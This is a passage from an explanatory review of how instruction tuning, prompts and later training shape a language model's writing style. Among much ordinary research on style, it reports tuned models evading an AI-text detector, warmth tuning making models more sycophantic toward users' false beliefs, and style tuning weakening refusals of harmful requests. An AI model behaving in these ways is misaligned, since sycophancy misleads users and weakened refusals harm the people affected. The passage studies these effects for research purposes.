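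Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the model's excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two excerpts, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The ratio for the experts' judgement of style after tuning was 8.16, which means that they chose the model's excerpt about 74% of the time. The table converts all eight results to percentages.

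| Readers | Question | Model preferred before tuning | Model preferred after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Lay readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| Lay readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The detector Pangram identified 97% of the models' excerpts as AI-written before tuning and 3%, or one excerpt in 30, afterwards. Before tuning, experts tended to reject the excerpts that the detector scored as more AI-like, and clichés accounted for 16.4% of that relationship. After tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Authors with more published work did not get better models.

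Of these experiments, this one most clearly suggests that ordinary supervised tuning can override a chat model's usual style. The tuning may have worked partly because an author's collected works are consistent, unlike most collections of human answers. But every request named the author, so the experiment did not test how the tuned models write by default. It also used more models and authors before tuning than after, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable.

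Text that detectors rarely flag may still have habits of its own. Detectors look for patterns typical of ordinary chat models, and a model tuned on one novelist may have different ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also collected only one excerpt from each tuned model, which can't show whether a model repeats the same phrase across many stories.

### Do new habits replace old ones?

The most recent counts suggest that a model can lose its best-known habit and still have a recognisable style. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people.

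The counts come from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same prompt, which did not ask it to imitate people or avoid known writing habits. The counts therefore reflect the models' default style, at least for web articles.

Graphite counts a word, phrase or pattern as a "tell" if it is frequent enough overall and a model uses it at least twice as often as people do. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models shared only 45% of them. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Some habits seem to appear by accident, such as the use of the word "goblins" by several versions of GPT-5.

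Claude changed in a similar way a few weeks later. According to Franzen, em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Claude Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5. Meanwhile, "can help you" became eight times as common and "is especially helpful" became twelve times as common. The number of tells fell only from 2,666 to 2,548.

Em dashes are therefore no longer a reliable sign of whether a person or a model wrote a text. *The Economist* published a count in August, quoted in Gruber (2026), in which only Claude used more em dashes than human writers and ChatGPT used markedly fewer. Opus 5.5 was released the following month, and by Graphite's count Claude is now also well below the human rate.

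Suppressing one habit may encourage others. The em dash often introduces a contrast or an afterthought, so a model that no longer uses it has to mark the contrast in another way, perhaps with "rather than". The habits may also be unrelated. There is no obvious reason why training that makes em dashes less probable would affect "rather than", so the phrase could be an old habit that remains while developers work on the better-known problem of em dashes.

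Graphite's counts do not show which of these explanations is right, because successive models may differ in their pretraining text as well as in every stage of post-training, and any of these differences could have caused a change. Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for the well-known habits and try to remove them, but called this a guess.

The evidence on overall distance from human writing is also mixed. Graphite measured how much the models' word use differed from people's, with 0 meaning no difference. The score fell from 0.064 to 0.052 between the two Claude models but rose from 0.101 to 0.109 between the two GPT models.

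A controlled test would change one habit in one model and then search for overused patterns again from scratch. Paech and colleagues came close to this with software that can run a second search after the first ban to catch substitute phrases. However, their published settings for the list of 2,000 patterns add no new phrases in that round. The suppression rates of 83% to 92% for Gemma also count only the phrases on the original list.

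Researchers compiled a fresh list of the trained Gemma model's 200 most overused words and phrases and compared it with the lists for other models and for human authors. The Gemma model's list was closer to the human authors' lists than any other model's was. For creative writing, at least, the phrases that moved to the top of its list were more like those a human author overuses. However, the comparison used only the phrases' ranking, so it did not show how heavily the model relied on them.

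## How far does a trained style spread beyond its examples?

A trained style can spread far beyond its examples or hardly at all. In one experiment, models tuned only on poems still answered ordinary questions in prose. In another, a model tuned to answer mathematics problems in Spanish also used Spanish in unrelated conversations. Tuning on a style can change other behaviour too, such as how readily a model corrects a user's mistake.

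### What the examples leave open

Suppose a developer tunes a model on 1,000 recipes in British spelling. The examples fit at least two rules, "use British spelling" and "use British spelling in recipes", and both give the same loss on the recipes. Whether the model also uses British spelling in business letters depends on how much a training step on a recipe changes its predictions for letters, which K measures in Ren and Sutherland's formula.

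Other examples in the training set can determine how far a style spreads, sometimes by accident. If a developer trains a model on recipes in British spelling and adds British business letters, the data no longer fits the narrow rule of using British spelling only in recipes. If the developer instead mixes the recipes into a general collection in American spelling, the data no longer fits the broad rule of using British spelling everywhere, and the loss is lowest for a model that uses it only in recipes. General data left in its original style can therefore restrict a new style to one kind of text as well as dilute it.

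Developers assemble post-training data from many such collections. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that this data shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely where it should stop.

### Narrow training and ordinary answers

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of narrow training. The researchers tuned two base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on one kind of task at a time, using 374 to 1,000 examples. They gave the tuned models general requests, and a judge model compared the answers with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA's varied examples. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

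| Training data | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA's answers without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |

Most of the narrowly tuned models had become rough general assistants. When asked how the American states got their names, they gave explanations rather than programs or poems. Only the chess-tuned model replied with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games nearly always start with one of a few moves. That would fit the evidence that the first words of an answer influence the rest.

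The mathematics-tuned model used the notation of its training examples when a request resembled a school mathematics problem. For most other requests it wrote normally but still ended with four hash signs and a number, as every training answer had. This ending may have spread further than the rest of the style because the end of an answer looks much the same whatever its subject.

The last row of the table helps explain why narrow training produced general answers. Hewitt and colleagues left the requests empty during training, so the model never saw which answer belonged to which request. It could still match them because the base model had already learned to. Given a request, the base Llama model rated the correct answer above the answer to another request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers begin by rephrasing the request, which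 could have revealed what was missing, and removing those openings made almost no difference.

Hewitt and colleagues even got similar results without training, by adjusting the base model's next-token scores with three handwritten rules. Hewitt's summary of the paper gives the numbers:

- The score of the end marker rises steadily, by 15 points over the first 250 tokens, so that answers stop.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change everywhere. For example, the opening angle bracket, which the base model tends to copy from the prompt's formatting, loses 4 points.
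- Every token already used in the answer loses 1.5 points, which cuts its probability relative to unused tokens to about 22% of what it was (e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22).

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than after tuning on poems. With any one rule removed, it won between 10.4% and 16.3%. So a few crude changes are enough to make a base model answer requests, and many kinds of training may produce such changes as a side effect.

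Developers who train on narrow examples risk getting a model that answers everything but uses the intended style only on familiar requests. But the models tested were small base models of their time, and the win rates measure general quality, so the evidence on style comes mainly from sample answers and one analysis of the mathematics-tuned model. Poetry is also unsuitable for most answers, unlike British spelling, which can be used in nearly all of them.

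### Styles that fit any answer

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, two traits that any answer can have. The tuned model also used Spanish and capitals when answering ordinary requests from UltraChat. In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The tuned model answered the ordinary requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, fairly close to the training mixture.

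The contrast with Hewitt's poems has at least two possible explanations. One is that Spanish and capitals suit any subject. The other is that GPT-4.1 was already a chat model, so the tuning could change how it answered without first teaching it to answer. No experiment here tests the two separately. British spelling also suits any subject, but it affects only a few words in each answer, so a mathematics set would give the model little practice with "colour" or "centre".

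Training can also unintentionally tie a style to a feature of the request. Murray and colleagues studied this in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of those uses in a single programming collection, and the model sometimes answers formally worded requests with unnecessary code.

In a similar accident, Tülu 3 learned to shorten its answers when a request has a certain layout. Its training data includes tasks that ask for a short answer about a passage, with headings such as "Context:". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into that layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The shorter answers left out the written working that helps with logic problems. Another model, Qwen2-7B,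 hardly changed.

### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

The goblins mentioned earlier are the best-documented case of a style spreading too far in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces them to a playful personality that users could select in ChatGPT.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases did not seem alarming, but both words became more common again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the words were concentrated among users of the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included instructions to be an enthusiastic mentor and use language playfully. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses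 used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the words also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, mentions might triple from 10 to 30 per 1,000 answers with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it. Because the words are rare, both changes are about the same increase in log-odds. The words stayed much rarer in ordinary answers, but restricting the reward to one personality did almost nothing to limit their proportional increase there.

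Reinforcement learning thus appears to have started the habit, which supervised tuning could then have strengthened. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as example answers. If some of those answers contain "goblin", tuning on them makes the word more likely, and it appears more often in the next set of outputs. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI did not publish a test that separates the effect of the reused examples from that of the reward.

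OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI also had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to the standing prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

### Effects on unrelated behaviour

A new style can also affect whether answers are correct. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had the answers rewritten in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same as far as possible. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports that the set contained 3,667 pairs of messages. The researchers tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and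 asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. Scores for broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, and the models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

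Tuning alone did not cause the warm models' extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a direct, unemotional tone. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but the gap in error rates was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

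It is harder to say whether the training changed only style. A warmer version of "No, that's wrong" may soften the correction, in which case the examples also teach some reluctance to disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues expected the effect because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so the two habits appear together in pretraining text. British spelling has no similar link to agreeing with false beliefs.

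But even word choice can have unexpected associations. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model tuned on outdated names for birds behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century. A model tuned on British spelling might likewise start quoting prices in pounds, as if its users lived in Britain.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed how documents can create such an association. They tuned models to explain science in the playful manner of a rubber duck, which alone did not change what the models said about friendship. They then repeated the tuning on models first trained on 1,000 documents about Ducky, an invented character who explains science in this way and also discourages human friendships. The documents alone changed neither behaviour, but after the tuning the models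 began urging users to let their friendships fade.

The effect was specific to the duck style. After tuning on science explanations in the style of a teacher or of Mickey, Qwen3.5-9B advised against friendship in 0% and 4% of answers, respectively. The associations could also form a chain. When a second set of documents described another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, tuning on the duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of test answers. A thousand documents about one character is unusually heavy exposure, and each test used only ten questions. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that tuning on a style also brings out whatever the training text strongly associates with it.

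Changes to the form of answers can have smaller effects, with a more mechanical cause. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tuned versions of Qwen3.8-27B on the same 519 Korean requests, changing only the answers. One test used questions about people that could not be answered from the prompt, so the model should have said the answer was unknown. Before tuning, it chose an answer anyway 18.59% of the time. The table shows averages over three training runs.

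| Training answers | Median length of the tuned model's answers | Change in how often it chose an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Long originals | 1,294 characters | −1.53 points |
| Originals cut short | 1,306 characters | −0.49 points |
| Short rewrites | 115 characters | +0.82 points |
| Short rewrites that keep doubts and questions | 195 characters | −0.48 points |

The differences are small, but the gap between the long originals and the short rewrites appeared in every run. Han could not establish which feature caused the gap. The version that kept expressions of doubt should have helped, but its three runs ranged from −2.52 to +1.71 points.

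Training on the cut originals did not make the model's own answers any shorter. The model would probably have written most of that text anyway, so it could learn to stop earlier only from the end marker, which is one token per answer. A developer who wants short answers should train on examples that have been rewritten to be short rather than cut.

Han's other test counted the required warnings in answers about investments, such as a warning that the customer could lose money. The model gave 27.6% of them before tuning and 6.1% after tuning on the short rewrites. When Han told both versions to answer in 200 characters or fewer, the difference disappeared, so most of the loss came from brevity. This result is less certain than the first because the records of the warning tests are not enough to confirm which version of the model wrote which answers.

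*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) found that style tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests written in the same style. The paper also found that adding a small amount of safety data in that style helps preserve the refusals.

### Setting the scope

Varied training examples help a style apply everywhere because no single feature then predicts when the style appears. If every example has the same system prompt, for instance, the model may use the style only when that prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can restrict a trait this way. A developer who wants British spelling by default should therefore vary the system prompts or leave many of them out.

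To learn a norm that applies only in some cases, a model also needs examples of cases where it doesn't apply, such as the near misses in the experiments by Stephan and colleagues. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Murray and colleagues found that the model learned to reject true premises as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples or adding questions with true premises and correct answers reduced the error. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

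Tan and colleagues used the same dependence on prompts to keep an unwanted trait out of the default style. They trained a model on responses written in Spanish and in capitals, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to each example, then removed the prompt for the test. The tuned model answered in English, still often in capitals. The earlier calculation suggests a reason. The prompt already makes Spanish very probable, so 1 − p is close to zero and the examples hardly push the model towards Spanish in general. A developer whose British examples also contain unwanted praise could try adding a prompt that asks for praise during training and removing it afterwards, although these experiments didn't test that.

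The method can also weaken the wanted trait. In GPT-4.1, the prompt about Spanish made the model less likely to write in capitals, a habit Tan and colleagues wanted to keep. Riché and Warncke report that varying the prompt's wording across examples can help the wanted trait spread again, but it also brings back more of the unwanted trait.

Explaining the reasons for a norm may also help a model apply it beyond the training examples. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), demonstrations of good conduct were often not enough to change a model's behaviour in new situations. Training the model to explain why some actions are better, or training it on fuller descriptions of its character, generalised better. Spelling needs less explanation than ethics, but giving reasons could help with a norm such as inclusive Polish, which depends on whom a noun refers to.

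Developers cannot rely on reading the examples to predict how far a style will spread. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so ordinary ones are probably easier to judge.

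A developer has to test the tuned model on unfamiliar kinds of request, including some from worried users. The tests should also cover requests that resemble the training examples but call for a different style, and all of them should be run with and without a system prompt. The developer should also compare the original and tuned models on questions that contain a false belief, and check for any word that has become much more common. A list of words written in advance isn't enough, since nobody at OpenAI would have thought to include "goblin".

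## Does the new default last through long conversations, contrary requests and later training?

Tuning stores a default style in the model's weights, so the style can last through a long conversation. But the words in the conversation can still override it, and later training can weaken it quickly. A model may handle one of these situations well and another badly. For example, it might keep to British spelling for a hundred messages, ignore a request for American spelling, and then lose the British default after further tuning on American text.

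### The conversation as evidence about style

The context for each new token includes the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. In pretraining text, a document that has used "color" six times will probably use it again, so each "color" in a conversation makes the next one more likely.

Suppose each American spelling in the context lowers the log-odds of the British form by 0.5 (an invented figure). After six American spellings, a model that initially wrote the British form 95% of the time would do so only about 49% of the time, while one that started at 99% would still do so 83% of the time. The long stretch of training that raises the rate from 95% to 99% therefore matters more in conversation than in single answers.

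Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, measured how far models adapt to the text around them. They tested eight sizes of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, each in a base and a tuned version. Each model read at least five turns of an everyday dialogue, film script or radio interview, then wrote one speaker's remaining turns.

The researchers compared each reply with the turn before it on length, function words, proper nouns and overall vocabulary. They scored length similarity as 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two word counts, so a 10-word reply to a 30-word turn scores 0.5. In 81% of cases, the models' replies matched the previous turn's length significantly better than randomly chosen turns did. In 79% of cases, the models' vocabulary was significantly closer to the other speaker's than the vocabulary of the original human replies was.

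Tuned models generally adapted less to the style of a conversation than base models did, although they repeated more proper nouns. Their own habits were part of the reason. For instance, the largest tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than people did, which made its replies less like the surrounding text. This is direct evidence that a trained habit can persist despite the style of a conversation, though only over short, scripted exchanges.

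On most measures, a model's first reply was more like the earlier turns of the speaker it replaced than those of the other speaker. A chatbot's own earlier answers may therefore affect its style more than the user's messages do. If so, an unwanted spelling such as "color" does more harm in the first answer than in the last, because later answers may copy it. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models adapt to earlier turns because of pretraining on documents that keep to one style, often because one person wrote them.

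### How prompted styles fade

Most research on long conversations concerns behaviour that a system prompt asks for. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. Only some of the 100 prompts were about style, and others covered answer formats, characters and facts to remember.

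Two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model talked to each other, each with its own instruction. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other copy's, which it could infer only from that copy's messages.

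Li and colleagues suggest that the system prompt loses influence because the model attends to it less. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly constant within an answer but dropped between turns. They then raised that share from π to π^k, with k below 1, so that a share of 4% becomes 20% when k is 0.5. The model followed the instructions for longer but did somewhat worse on general knowledge. The result supports their explanation but does not rule out others, such as the growing amount of text in a competing style.

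*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. A judge model rated how well the answers matched the character's style, and these ratings fell over time, more so when users asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe, than when they interviewed the character. On a personality test, the models' answers moved towards those of the same models with no character assigned. The conversations always fitted within the models' context windows, the maximum text they can take in, so the instruction to play the character was still part of the input.

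Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found a similar return to the default with two prompted tones, sarcastic and cold. They replayed 100 scripts, each containing 100 user messages, on three models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually stopped following users' constraints and went back to their usual way of answering.

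These results favour tuning, since the models return to the style they learned in training. But that style came from the developer's whole post-training process. A style added later with a few thousand examples may be weaker. If so, the models could return to their earlier style during a long conversation.

### How trained styles hold up

Few experiments compare trained and prompted behaviour over a long conversation. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, did so with simulated public meetings. They tuned three models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, then had the models play the participants. They used a classifier to predict the intended speaker of each remark and compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting.

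With prompts alone, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-OSS, 4 for Llama and 10 for Qwen. After tuning, it fell by 5 points for GPT-OSS and 9 for Llama, and rose by 10 for Qwen. Tuning helped GPT-OSS and Qwen but not Llama, though the estimates are imprecise. The tuned models still had system prompts describing their characters, and every model saw only the latest 1,024 tokens of the meeting. The test measures recognisable ways of speaking, which include a person's opinions as well as their style.

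A change in the weights has a clear advantage over a prompt because a long conversation can't push it out of the context window. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) found that a style they wrote into the weights continued after the system prompt dropped out of the context. They edited the weights with a formula rather than by training on examples, but a tuned style should have the same advantage.

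A trained character can shift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks how closely three models' internal states match their usual assistant character. The states moved away from it most often in philosophical and therapy-like conversations, and stayed stable in conversations about coding. According to a later review in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), discussions of the model's own nature and conversations with vulnerable users were particularly likely to cause drift. These measurements cover internal activity, so they don't show whether spelling or phrasing also changed.

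A direct test of whether British spelling lasts would leave the system prompt empty and compare how often the model uses it in its first ten and last ten answers, counting only words that British and American English spell differently. Each conversation would be run in two versions, one where the user's messages contain no regional forms and one where the user writes American English. If British spelling declines only in the second version, the cause is the user's spelling rather than the length of the conversation.

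### When the user asks for something else

A model should normally drop its default style when a user asks for a different one. If someone requests American spelling and the model still writes "colour", it has learned the default too rigidly. AMALIA had this problem with requests for Brazilian Portuguese. But a passing remark or a quotation in another style usually shouldn't change the model's style.

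Training can make a model both more likely to follow its default when nothing contradicts it and easier to sway from that default with a prompt. The clearest example is *The Culture Within*, an October 2026 study of cultural judgements by Arif, Danisman and colleagues. It uses 9,261 scenarios based on a guide to customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host what to do. The documented custom is to open the present later. Some prompts state this custom, while others state the opposite.

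The researchers tuned three models on 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries, using prompts that named the country but stated no custom. They also trained a second version of each model with additional prompts, some stating a true custom and some a false one. When the custom was false, the example answer corrected it before giving advice. The table shows how often the models' advice matched the documented custom in new scenarios from the same countries.

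| Model and training | Country only | True custom stated | False custom stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 58.6% | 93.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama, first version | 70.4% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama, with added prompts | 70.1% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, untuned | 63.9% | 93.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemma, first version | 73.9% | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, with added prompts | 71.5% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
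| Qwen 3.5 27B, untuned | 73.7% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen, first version | 78.2% | 100.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen, with added prompts | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

The first round of tuning raised agreement with the documented customs by up to 11.8 points when the prompt named only the country. But it also made every model more likely to accept a false custom. Arif and colleagues conclude that the models learned to follow whatever the prompt stated. None of the training prompts included a false claim, so nothing in the examples discouraged this.

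The added prompts largely solved that problem, even for eight countries that the researchers had left out of training. But when the stated custom was true, the models scored 5 to 7 points lower than the untuned models and, in the countries used for training, 10 to 13 points lower than the first tuned versions. They had become somewhat too likely to reject correct information. Since the second training set also included true customs and statements of values, the false customs may not account for all of the change.

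The wording of the claim also mattered. Before tuning, Qwen gave the documented advice 5% of the time when the prompt attributed a false custom to a guidebook, but 91% of the time when the user expressed doubt about it. The models still contained the correct information. Among the cases Llama got right when given only the country, it answered 25.5% correctly after a false custom was added, and 88.9% when the researchers blocked its attention to that claim.

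None of this measures writing style, and a developer shouldn't copy the training set directly, because a request for American spelling doesn't call for a correction the way a false statement about Indonesia does. For a style norm, the example answers should comply with the near misses described earlier, such as requests for American English. They should keep to the default when a prompt merely contains another style, such as an American article to summarise. The study suggests that a model needs both kinds of example to learn the difference, and that too many of one kind could make it ignore requests for another style or abandon the default too easily.

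### Why later training may favour the pretraining text

Developers often train a model further after giving it a new style, for example to improve its coding. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that this later training affects what a model learned in tuning much more than what it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats the model as a program for compressing text. As in the measure of task complexity, likelier tokens take fewer bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. If one model has to compress several datasets together, it saves the most space by fitting the largest. When new data disturbs the model, its fit to each original dataset changes roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

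|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the tuning set, later training changes the model's fit to the tuning set about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The argument makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the model learned all the datasets together, weighted by size, but real tuning comes after pretraining and can reverse a choice between two words with relatively few examples. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers name as the main limitation of their theory. The formula is therefore a better reason to expect the new default to be fragile than a way to predict how long British spelling will last.

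In one experiment, the researchers saved three successive versions of a model during tuning and had each write answers. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training loss was lower for later versions trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions used different texts, so the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

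The experiment most relevant to writing style used film reviews. The researchers tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often they completed a review's opening positively. Models trained on more positive reviews started out more positive, but during the negative training their scores fell faster and ended lower. The scores fell steeply at first, then more slowly. In further tests, the early drop and later levelling off were more pronounced in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

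Sentiment is related to tone, but it also affects what a review claims about the film. The second round of training also taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the fall was not purely a return to pretraining. The log-odds calculation used earlier predicts a fast reversal even without any special pull from the pretraining text. Going from 24% to 95% "colours" took about 230 choice points, but going back takes only about 72 with "colors", because each one changes the model more when it gives "colors" a low probability. From 99%, the return would still take only about 89. But the calculation does not explain why the models with more positive training ended lower.

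### The rebound force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the same process step by step. They consider the probability that a model's answer has a desired property, such as safety or a particular style. They split a training step's effect on this probability into a driving force, which depends on the new examples, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current predictions.

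For a single choice between two spellings, in the simplest version of their formula, the change in the probability p of "colours" is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (rebound + driving)

The rebound force is 1 − 2p. The driving force is +1 if the training example contains "colours" and −1 if it contains "colors". At p = 95%, the rebound force is −0.9, so the total force is 0.1 for a "colours" example and −1.9 for a "colors" example, which is 19 times as strong. The rebound force therefore slows training towards a norm and speeds up training away from it.

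The rebound force does not move a model back by itself. If 95% of the later examples contain "colours", the average driving force is +0.9 and the two forces cancel out. The formula also has no separate term for pretraining. The same reasoning applies to any strongly learned behaviour, including an unwanted one. In tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave also returned quickly towards normal when they were retrained on ordinary answers.

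The formula also predicts that a behaviour is more fragile if the model has learned only a narrow range of ways to express it. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to varied styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on the narrower sets lost the behaviour faster, even when the later training used general examples unrelated to safety. If this carries over to spelling, it is another reason to vary the subjects and kinds of text in the examples. Some narrowness is unavoidable, because a spelling such as "colours" has to stay the same in every example.

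A model can retain traces of a behaviour it has lost. The researchers trained models on film reviews with one sentiment, reversed the training until the scores were close to where they had started, and then trained the models on the first kind of review again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the sentiment, although their scores before relearning were about the same. Tests with safe answers and with misbehaviour showed the same pattern. A compliance rate therefore doesn't measure everything that remains of earlier tuning, and a developer may be able to restore a lost style with fewer examples than it first took.

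These experiments are consistent with the theory but do not measure the two forces directly, which would be impractical in a large model. The theory covers only supervised tuning on limited data and assumes that the links between different contexts, K in the earlier formula, stay fairly stable. It may not describe long commercial training that includes reinforcement learning.

There is less direct evidence on style, but it is more encouraging. The dialect features in Painter and colleagues' models mostly lasted through later preference training, as did AMALIA's European Portuguese. Neither project tested the effect of later training examples that favoured the competing variety of the language.

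Later training may undo a default for a minority form such as British spelling, because ordinary data favours the competing form, as the chat collections that Nayeem and Rafiei examined did. A developer who can't convert a new collection to British spelling before training on it can finish with a short round of training on British examples. Either way, the developer has to measure the compliance rate again, since an earlier result no longer applies once the weights have changed.

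## When do prompts, preference training or other methods work better?

A prompt is usually better when the model can already write well in the desired style when asked and the developer controls every deployment. Preference training helps most when the developer knows exactly what the model should stop writing. Adapters suit organisations that need several styles from one model. The table compares these methods with instruction tuning.

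| Method | What the developer needs | What changes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A rule or a few examples | The context of each request | The model follows it only partly, or less as a conversation grows |
| Instruction tuning | Example answers | The weights | The model also learns unintended features of the examples |
| Style adapter | Text in the wanted style | Added weights, which the developer can remove | The model follows other instructions less well |
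| Style vector | Two sets of answers in opposite styles | The weights, by an adjustable amount | The effect weakens on other kinds of task |
| Preference training on pairs | A better and a worse answer to each request | The weights | The model ranks the pairs correctly but keeps its habit |
| Reinforcement learning | A way to score answers | The weights | The model finds an unwanted way to score well |

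### Prompting an untuned model

Lin and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone could make a base model behave like an assistant. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of system instructions and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all. In the examples, the assistant declines to help someone torture a friend, explains how a detective can question a suspect lawfully, and lists types of renewable energy. All three answers open with a greeting. The two longer ones continue with a numbered list and end with an invitation to ask more questions.

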